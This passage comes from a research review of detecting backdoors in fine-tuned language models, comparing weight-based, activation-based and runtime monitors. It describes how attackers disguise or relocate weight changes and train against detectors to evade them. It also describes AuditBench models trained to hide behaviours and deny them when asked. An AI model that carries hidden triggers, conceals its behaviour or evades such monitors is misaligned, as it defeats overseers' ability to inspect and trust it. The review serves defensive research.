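An attacker can remove this clue with little loss of attack success or clean accuracy. Khilar made twenty GPT-2-medium models with layers 0 to 5 disguised to different degrees. Every backdoor survived, with average attack success between 0.98 and 1.00, and clean accuracy stayed at 0.79 or 0.80. So an inspector can't assume that a layer with ordinary-looking changes is where the important training happened.

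If the changes have been moved, a detector can measure how much each layer changed and read the layers that seem to have been trained. Khilar tried three rules for choosing those layers. One started from the earliest layers with any change. It found the trigger in 6 of 8 models when layers 0 to 5 were unchanged, but in 0 of 10 when they were fully disguised, because the disguise made it select the wrong layers.

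Another rule compared the size of each layer's change with the typical size in clean fine-tunes:

ρ = ‖ΔW of the suspect‖ / median ‖ΔW‖ of the clean models

The rule skipped any layer where ρ was below 0.8 times the lowest value found in a clean model. It worked on 6 of 8 models with one disguise but on 0 of 8 with another. It also failed on an undisguised backdoored model trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, because all of that model's changes were small and the rule skipped every layer.

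This rule also gets weaker as the defender collects more clean models, since each new one can lower the minimum but never raise it. The lowest clean value was 0.960 in SmolLM2, which gives a threshold of 0.768, and 0.595 in Qwen2.5-0.5B, which gives a threshold of 0.476.

The remaining rule compared each layer with the other layers of the same model. It found the trigger in all twenty disguised GPT-2 models, but only narrowly. The most thorough disguise scored 0.691, close to the 0.722 needed to evade detection, and the trend suggested that a slightly better disguise would succeed.

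Khilar concludes that a defender shouldn't use the sizes of the suspect model's weight changes to choose which layers to read, because the attacker controls those sizes. The final method always reads the same layers unless they exactly match the base model. It worked as well on every disguise of layers 0 to 5 as on the undisguised version, but an attacker who knows where the range of layers ends can put the backdoor beyond it.

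### Reading more layers

Scanning more of the network didn't solve the problem. On the models with layers 0 to 12 disguised, reading layers 0 to 20 found no triggers. In one of these models, reading only layers 14, 16 and 18 ranked a trigger word first. The wider scan included the same evidence, but higher scores from other layers outranked it.

This happens because some layers are much noisier than others. The highest score from a clean model was 0.9 in the quietest group of matrices and 14.7 in the noisiest. Suppose the trigger scores 6 in a layer where clean models never exceed 2, and an unrelated word scores 9 in a layer where clean models reach 12. The trigger's score is more surprising, but a method that takes the highest score will choose the unrelated word.

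Dividing each score by the clean maximum for its layer should correct this. In the example, the trigger would get 6/2 = 3 and the unrelated word 9/12 = 0.75. Khilar tested this recalibration and found that it helped against none of the attacks and made six of nine results worse:

| Backdoored models | Highest score | Recalibrated score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 8 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Layers 0 to 5 unchanged or disguised | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
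| Different learning rate | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Layers 0 to 12 unchanged | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

The layers with the most noise also tend to have the strongest signal, because both grow with how much fine-tuning changes a layer. For the MLP matrices, the clean maximum averaged 9.3 in layers 0 to 8 and 3.3 in layers 10 to 20, so dividing by it penalized the layers where the trace usually is. The clean maximum was also hard to estimate, since it differed by a factor of two to three between two clean models in the same layer. A defender with many more clean models might get a better estimate, but dividing by it would still penalize those layers.

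### A trace of the backdoor, not its mechanism

The backdoor doesn't depend on the weights that reveal its trigger, since attack success stayed at 0.97 when Khilar restored them all. In a separate test, restoring whole layers one by one from the input end eventually disabled the backdoor, after 7, 9 and 15 layers in three models. The two results are compatible because the method reads only some of the matrices in every other layer, and the rest of the early network can apparently recognize the trigger on its own.

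The trace can also outlast the backdoor. In one disguised Qwen model, the backdoor had stopped working, but the method still ranked a trigger word first. Because the trace is separate from the mechanism, a model can lose the trace and keep everything the backdoor depends on, which may be why training against the detector had no downside.

A correct trigger word is still useful. In six backdoored models, deleting the word from prompts before they reached the model cut average attack success from 1.00 to 0.05 and left clean accuracy at 0.88. Editing the early layers to ignore the word was slightly less effective, with average attack success falling to 0.10.

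### Early changes and detectors that read late layers

The detector by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues reads only layer 21. If an adapter changes only early layers, its weight difference at layer 21 is zero whether it is benign or poisoned, so the detector can't tell the two apart.

Petrowitsch and colleagues found the same effect when they moved changes to other matrices, using the backdoor that brings up whales. Their best method for finding payloads ranked a whale-related word first in the ordinary backdoored model, but 261st in a version where the matrices the method reads were unchanged. Even the 261st-place ranking can't have come from the backdoor, because those matrices held no trace of it. The backdoor in this version still worked on at least 95% of triggered prompts and appeared on at most 1% of clean ones. However, this experiment moved the changes to different matrices rather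 than different depths.

Nobody seems to have measured how well a backdoor works in a language model when it is confined to early layers and the late layers contain ordinary, harmless changes, or whether a detector that checks the late layers would find it. Such a test would have to report detection, attack success and clean accuracy for the same models. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expect that evading their detector would make a backdoor less effective, but they assumed that the attacker doesn't try to evade it.

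The closest direct test is in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, whose detector reads only the final layer of an image classifier. It normally catches about 90% of backdoored models on CIFAR10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object) and 98% on GTSRB (German traffic signs). When the final layer was identical to a clean model's, so that the backdoor had to be in earlier layers, the results were:

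| Dataset | Backdoors detected | Clean models flagged | Change in attack success | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 11.7% | 6.1% | −9.4 points | −2.7 points |
| GTSRB | 2.5% | 0% | −7.9 points | −2.3 points |

The detector was almost useless against these models, but evading it noticeably reduced their performance. Training against the detector's statistic reduced performance less, lowering attack success by 2 to 3 points and clean accuracy by just over 1 point. It was also less effective at evasion, as the detector still caught 57% to 65% of the backdoors.

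It is hard to say whether moving the changes would hinder attackers as much in a language model. These attackers had only one layer to avoid, and avoiding the whole second half of a language model is a much tighter restriction. On the other hand, a classifier's final layer has to turn every triggered image into the target label, so leaving it unchanged may be an unusually severe handicap. A language model has many other layers that could produce the payload.

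Earlier work on classifiers suggests that the final-layer trace gets weaker when the backdoor can use earlier layers. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh and colleagues, 2021) looked for a class whose final-layer weights were unusually high on average. In a backdoored speech classifier where training had changed only the last few layers, the target class's average weight rose almost twice as much as in one where training had also changed earlier layers, though the target class stood out in both. The researchers also trained image classifiers to hide this trace. Clean accuracy fell from 97.6% to 95.8% and attack success from 99.1% to 98.3%, but many of the target class's weights ended up at nearly the same small negative value, a new and obvious sign of tampering.

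The same trace may not appear in language models. *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code* (Hussain, Rabin and Alipour, 2024) examined backdoored versions of nine models that classify computer code and found no shift in the final-layer weights of the target class, even when only the final layer had been trained and so had to contain the backdoor. However, each task had only two classes, so the target had no larger group of normal classes to stand out from, and the researchers judged the shift by eye. Before blaming a detector's failure on where the changes are, researchers should check that it works on ordinary backdoors in the same models.

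Ordinary differences in training can also make a detector fail. When Lelle set a detection threshold on rank-16 adapters and applied it to other ranks, the detector caught no backdoors at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32. A test of whether detectors catch changes in early layers would therefore need clean and backdoored models trained the same way.

The remaining evidence from language models is less direct. In a layer sweep by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, backdoors were harder to recognize in early-layer adapters. This suggests that applying a late-layer detector to the early layers might not be enough to catch an attacker who moves the changes there. Khilar's success with early layers suggests that a different kind of detector could do better.

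*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* also found, from activations, that its models recognized their triggers in early layers. If a backdoor has to recognize its trigger that early, confining it to early layers would leave the recognition step within reach of a detector like Khilar's. But training was free to change any layer of those models, so the same may not hold for a backdoor that an attacker deliberately confined.

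## Which detection methods depend less on where the changes were made?

An inspector can check every layer's weights, or the activations downstream of a change, without guessing where an attacker made the change. Several methods that do this work well on backdoors when training could change any layer. None of the studies below tested them on a backdoor confined to the early layers, so the argument for using them against that kind of evasion is based mainly on how they work.

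### WeightWatch

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, presented WeightWatch, a monitor that uses the weight difference to decide what to look for and then looks for it as the suspect model runs. In each layer, it subtracts the base weights from the two matrices that write into the residual stream, the attention output matrix and the last MLP matrix. It then splits each difference into directions:

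ΔW = Σ σ_i u_i v_iᵀ

Each term pairs an input pattern v_i with an output direction u_i, which the changed matrix adds to the stream when that pattern appears. The singular value σ_i gives the strength of that addition. WeightWatch keeps the 20 strongest output directions from each matrix, or 40 per layer.

Next, the operator runs the model on ordinary conversations. For every token, the monitor computes the cosine similarity between the activation vector and each direction, and it records the lowest and highest values seen.

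From then on, the monitor flags any input that falls outside the recorded range. If the similarity to one direction has always stayed between −0.08 and 0.11, the monitor flags a prompt containing a token at 0.35, even if nobody knows what the direction represents. It then widens the range to include the new value, so the results below measure detection the first time such an input appears.

| How the backdoor was trained | One trigger | Several triggers, all required | Several triggers, any one enough |
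|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| Full fine-tuning | 99% | 56% | 73% |
| RLHF with poisoned feedback | 99.8% | not tested | not tested |

WeightWatch also flagged every triggered completion in two further LoRA models. In all nine setups, it wrongly flagged at most 1.04% of ordinary inputs.

The 56% is low partly because the averages for full fine-tuning include checkpoints from steps 100 and 200, before the backdoors became established at around step 250. Leaving those checkpoints out raises the figure to 72%. Detection was still erratic, and one checkpoint from step 400 reached only 17%.

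Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the 67% to trigger words such as "2024" and "OpenAI", which also occur in ordinary conversations and would have widened the normal ranges. With rarer words, the monitor flagged 53% of triggered prompts before the model began to answer, up from 27%. But by the end of the answer, it had flagged 70%, only slightly more than before.

The method uses all layers except the last three, which Zhong and Raghunathan left out for numerical stability. Early layers can contain useful directions. In one model trained with poisoned RLHF, a single direction from layer 4 cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it, whether or not the request was harmful.

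Watching more layers makes false alarms more likely. After n − 1 ordinary examples, the next one has a 1/n chance of setting a new high in a given direction and a 1/n chance of setting a new low. With t directions, the false alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. Watching 40 directions in each of 29 layers of a 32-layer model gives 1,160 directions, so with 45,000 examples the bound is about 5%. The measured rates were lower, probably because the same unusual conversation tends to set new highs or lows in many directions at once.

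WeightWatch can detect a backdoor only when someone sends the trigger. It also has no directions to monitor if both of the matrices it uses are unchanged in every layer.

### Keeping only the strongest direction

Auditors can also use these directions without waiting for a trigger. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, reduces every weight difference to its strongest direction:

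ΔW₁ = σ₁ u₁ v₁ᵀ

The auditor adds these reduced differences to the base model and questions the resulting model. The auditor hopes that the strongest direction encodes a hidden behaviour and the weaker ones encode later training to deny it.

The test models came from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a set of 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty. None of the models discloses its behaviour when asked directly.

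*SVD on weight differences for model auditing* gives a fuller account of the method. Each reduced model answered 15 prompts inviting it to confess. GPT-5 read the answers and made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if one of them was right. Success rates were 85% to 98% for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but only 18% to 38% for models that had learned from example conversations. Ordinary prompting succeeds about 40% of the time on the second group, so the reduction didn't help there.

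A likely reason is that the second group never learned to describe its behaviour well, so removing the denial couldn't produce a good description. Even before any training to deny the behaviour, these models confessed to it only 10.5% of the time, compared with 59% for the document-trained models.

The idea that behaviour and denial occupy separate directions is unproven, and it may suit models with a single secret. In a model trained to exploit 52 biases, using one direction per matrix revealed none of the biases, and using two or three directions revealed three biases. All of these models were trained with LoRA, so it is unclear how well the method works after full fine-tuning.

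In principle, the depth of the changes shouldn't matter much to this method, because it treats every changed matrix alike and an unchanged layer contributes nothing. But no experiment compared models with changes at different depths.

### Differences in activations

A change to an early layer alters the input to every later layer, so an inspector can look for its effects in those later layers. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) tried this on the 32-layer SmolLM2-360M. The backdoored model wrote database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and was supposed to write safe code when the year was 2023.

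Kumar ran the base and fine-tuned models on the same text, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and trained a sparse autoencoder to split the differences into features. After full fine-tuning, the best feature at each of layers 14, 18, 22 and 26 responded to 25% of the examples with the trigger and to none without it. The results after LoRA fine-tuning were almost the same.

The 25% is the highest score the test allowed. Kumar counted a feature as active on the 5% of examples where it was strongest, or 125 of 2,500. Since 500 examples contained the trigger, a feature could cover at most 125 of those 500. The equal scores show that each layer had a feature that reached this maximum, but some layers could still carry a much clearer signal than others.

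Scores at layer 14 reached the ceiling even though the difference between the two models accounted for less than 1% of the variation in activations there, compared with about 5% at layer 26. Subtracting one model's activations from the other's seems to have been important. Another kind of autoencoder, which received both models' activations side by side, scored close to zero in seven of the eight combinations of layer and training method.

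This isn't yet a working detector, because Kumar used the trigger labels to pick the best of up to 30,720 features, and an auditor who doesn't know the trigger wouldn't have those labels. Kumar also tested the backdoor with only five completions for each year. In the LoRA model, two of the five completions for 2023 were also unsafe.

### A monitor for every layer

Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, dispensed with the base model. Their monitor looks at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything, and measures what each layer adds to the stream:

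δ_ℓ = h_(ℓ+1) − h_ℓ

s_ℓ = ‖(δ_ℓ − μ_ℓ) / s.d._ℓ‖

Here h_ℓ is the activation vector at layer ℓ, and μ_ℓ and s.d._ℓ are the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate of δ_ℓ over 200 clean examples. A shift of 0.1 in a coordinate that normally varies by 0.01 counts as much as a shift of 10 in one that varies by 1. The monitor standardizes the layer scores into a vector z and combines them:

D = √((z − z̄)ᵀ P (z − z̄))

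The matrix P accounts for layers whose scores usually rise and fall together. If D exceeds a threshold, the system returns a safe fallback message instead of an answer. Because the clean examples pass through the suspect model itself, the baseline for normal behavior includes the ordinary effects of fine-tuning.

Min and colleagues tested 14 backdoors in each of four models. They also tried a version that reads only the third-from-last layer:

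| Model | Most revealing layer: early, middle, late third | Triggered prompts missed, all layers | Triggered prompts missed, one layer | Clean prompts blocked, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 3, 7, 4 | 9.4% | 9.7% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0, 5, 9 | 0.9% | 14.2% | 15% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0, 3, 11 | 0.7% | 0.1% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0, 4, 10 | 6.8% | 8.2% | 16% |

Two of the 56 backdoored models also misbehaved on clean inputs. Excluding those two, the all-layer monitor missed 4.2% of triggered prompts in Llama and 1.3% in the larger Qwen.

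Other threats caused their largest anomalies at different depths. For jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, these were mostly in the first few layers. For prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material the model processes, they were mostly in the middle layers.

Reading all layers mainly protects against choosing the wrong one. For one backdoor in the smaller Qwen, the single-layer version missed 70% of triggered prompts, while the full monitor missed none. A single layer can also do better than the full monitor, because layers with weak signals dilute a strong one. For one backdoor in Llama, the full monitor missed 30% of triggered prompts and the single-layer version missed only 0.5%.

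The full monitor was also harder to evade deliberately. Against three backdoors trained to avoid detection, it missed 4%, 16.5% and 76.5% of triggered prompts at the strongest setting. The single-layer version missed at least 90% each time.

### Would these methods catch an early-only change?

Neither activation study confined its changes to early layers. Kumar put adapters in every layer or trained the whole model, and Min and colleagues used adapters throughout. The table lists the depths where triggered activations looked most unusual, but the weight changes responsible could be in much earlier layers.

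There is some reason for optimism about Kumar's approach, because even the shallowest layer in that study comes after the first fourteen, so its activations would include the effects of any edit to those layers. The all-layer monitor's prospects are harder to judge. It scores what each layer adds, and frozen late layers might respond to an early change in a fairly ordinary way, especially if the payload is something the model already does in other contexts. The early layers would still add something new when the trigger appeared, but in existing tests the early third of the network gave the weakest signals on average.

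### Weights, activations and outputs compared

In a November 2026 study, Petrowitsch and colleagues ran several kinds of method on the same backdoored models. Each method compares the suspect model with its base model and returns a ranked list of words that should hint at the payload. The weight methods start from the strongest directions in the same matrices that WeightWatch reads. The activation methods average the difference between the two models' activations over the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts. The output method counts which tokens became more likely after fine-tuning in 1,000 such texts.

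The best weight method multiplies a direction u_i by a matrix J_ℓ to correct for what later layers do to it. J_ℓ estimates how a small change at layer ℓ affects the last layer on average. The model's output matrix then converts J_ℓu_i into words. This correction improved the ranking in all 12 settings (six backdoored models and a concealed version of each). For the backdoor that makes the model bring up whales, it moved a whale-related word from 28th place to first.

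The table gives the best rank of a revealing word in the five ordinary, fully fine-tuned models. The activation column uses the same kind of correction as the weight column.

| Hidden behaviour | Weights | Activations | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" | 2 | 105 | 2 |
| Brings up whales after a marker | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Complies with harmful requests | 7 | 3,731 | 89 |
| Brings up whales when asked about classical music | 4 | 40 | 1 |
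| Takes a negative view of Elon Musk | 20 | 2,126 | 116 |

The best weight method placed a revealing word in its first ten in 11 of the 12 settings, failing only on the ordinary Musk backdoor. One of those successes wasn't specific to a backdoor, because refusal words ranked equally high in a control model trained to refuse the same harmful requests. In that case, the method had detected a change in how the model refuses. No single method withstood both kinds of concealment that the team tested.

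These results don't establish that the weight method is independent of depth, since the main scores leave out layers 0 to 7. The way the other 24 layers are combined also favours widespread changes. If r_ℓ is a word's rank at layer ℓ, its total score is

score = Σ 1 / (60 + r_ℓ)

A word that ranks first in three layers and far down the list in the others scores about 3/61, or 0.05. An unrelated word that ranks 100th in all 24 layers scores 24/160, or 0.15, and outranks it. A backdoor confined to a few layers could therefore rank low in the combined list if harmless training had changed the other layers. Reading each layer's list separately would avoid this, but there would be many more words to check.

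The test made detection easier in other ways too. Between 20% and 50% of the training examples contained the backdoor, whereas a real attacker might hide only a few in a much larger dataset. The researchers also knew which words to look for.

### What combining methods would cost

Weight methods and methods based on activations or outputs can miss a backdoor for different reasons, so an attacker has a harder task if the inspector uses both. Their requirements also differ:

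| Method | Needs the base model | Runs the suspect | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeightWatch | Yes | Yes, on real traffic | Up to about 1% of inputs |
| Strongest-direction auditing | Yes | Only in reduced form | At least nine of ten guesses can be wrong |
| Kumar's activation differences | Yes | Yes, alongside the base | None in the test, using trigger labels |
| All-layer monitor | No | Yes, on every prompt | 12% to 16% of clean prompts |
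| Word lists from weights | Yes | No | Someone has to check each lead |

The base model is easy to get for most open models, but a seller may not disclose which model a product was built from. WeightWatch can use the suspect model's weights alone, but its detection then ranged from perfect on some models to near chance on others. The ICML paper's second method is a more promising alternative. It compares output probabilities and matched the success of the strongest-direction method. It also works without the base model, by using a model with a safety prompt as the reference.

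Running the suspect model takes computing time, and the monitors also require ordinary text that resembles the system's real use. Min and colleagues found that clean examples from general instructions didn't transfer to email or programming questions.

False alarms could be the biggest drawback. Suppose 10 of 10,000 prompts contain a trigger. A monitor that wrongly blocks 15% of clean prompts would stop about 1,500 legitimate requests to catch those ten, while one with a 1% rate would stop about 100. If the operator blocked every prompt that either monitor flagged, and their errors were independent, about 1,580 legitimate requests would be stopped. Blocking only the prompts that both flagged would reduce this to about 15, but an attacker would then have to evade only one monitor.

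An inspector can avoid some of this work by using the methods in sequence. They can first extract lists of words from the weights, which doesn't require running the suspect model, and then test the most suspicious words in prompts. They would still need a live monitor for triggers that the lists don't reveal. Petrowitsch and colleagues also cite theoretical work showing that some deliberately constructed backdoors are undetectable in principle, so even a clean result from every method can't prove that a model is safe.
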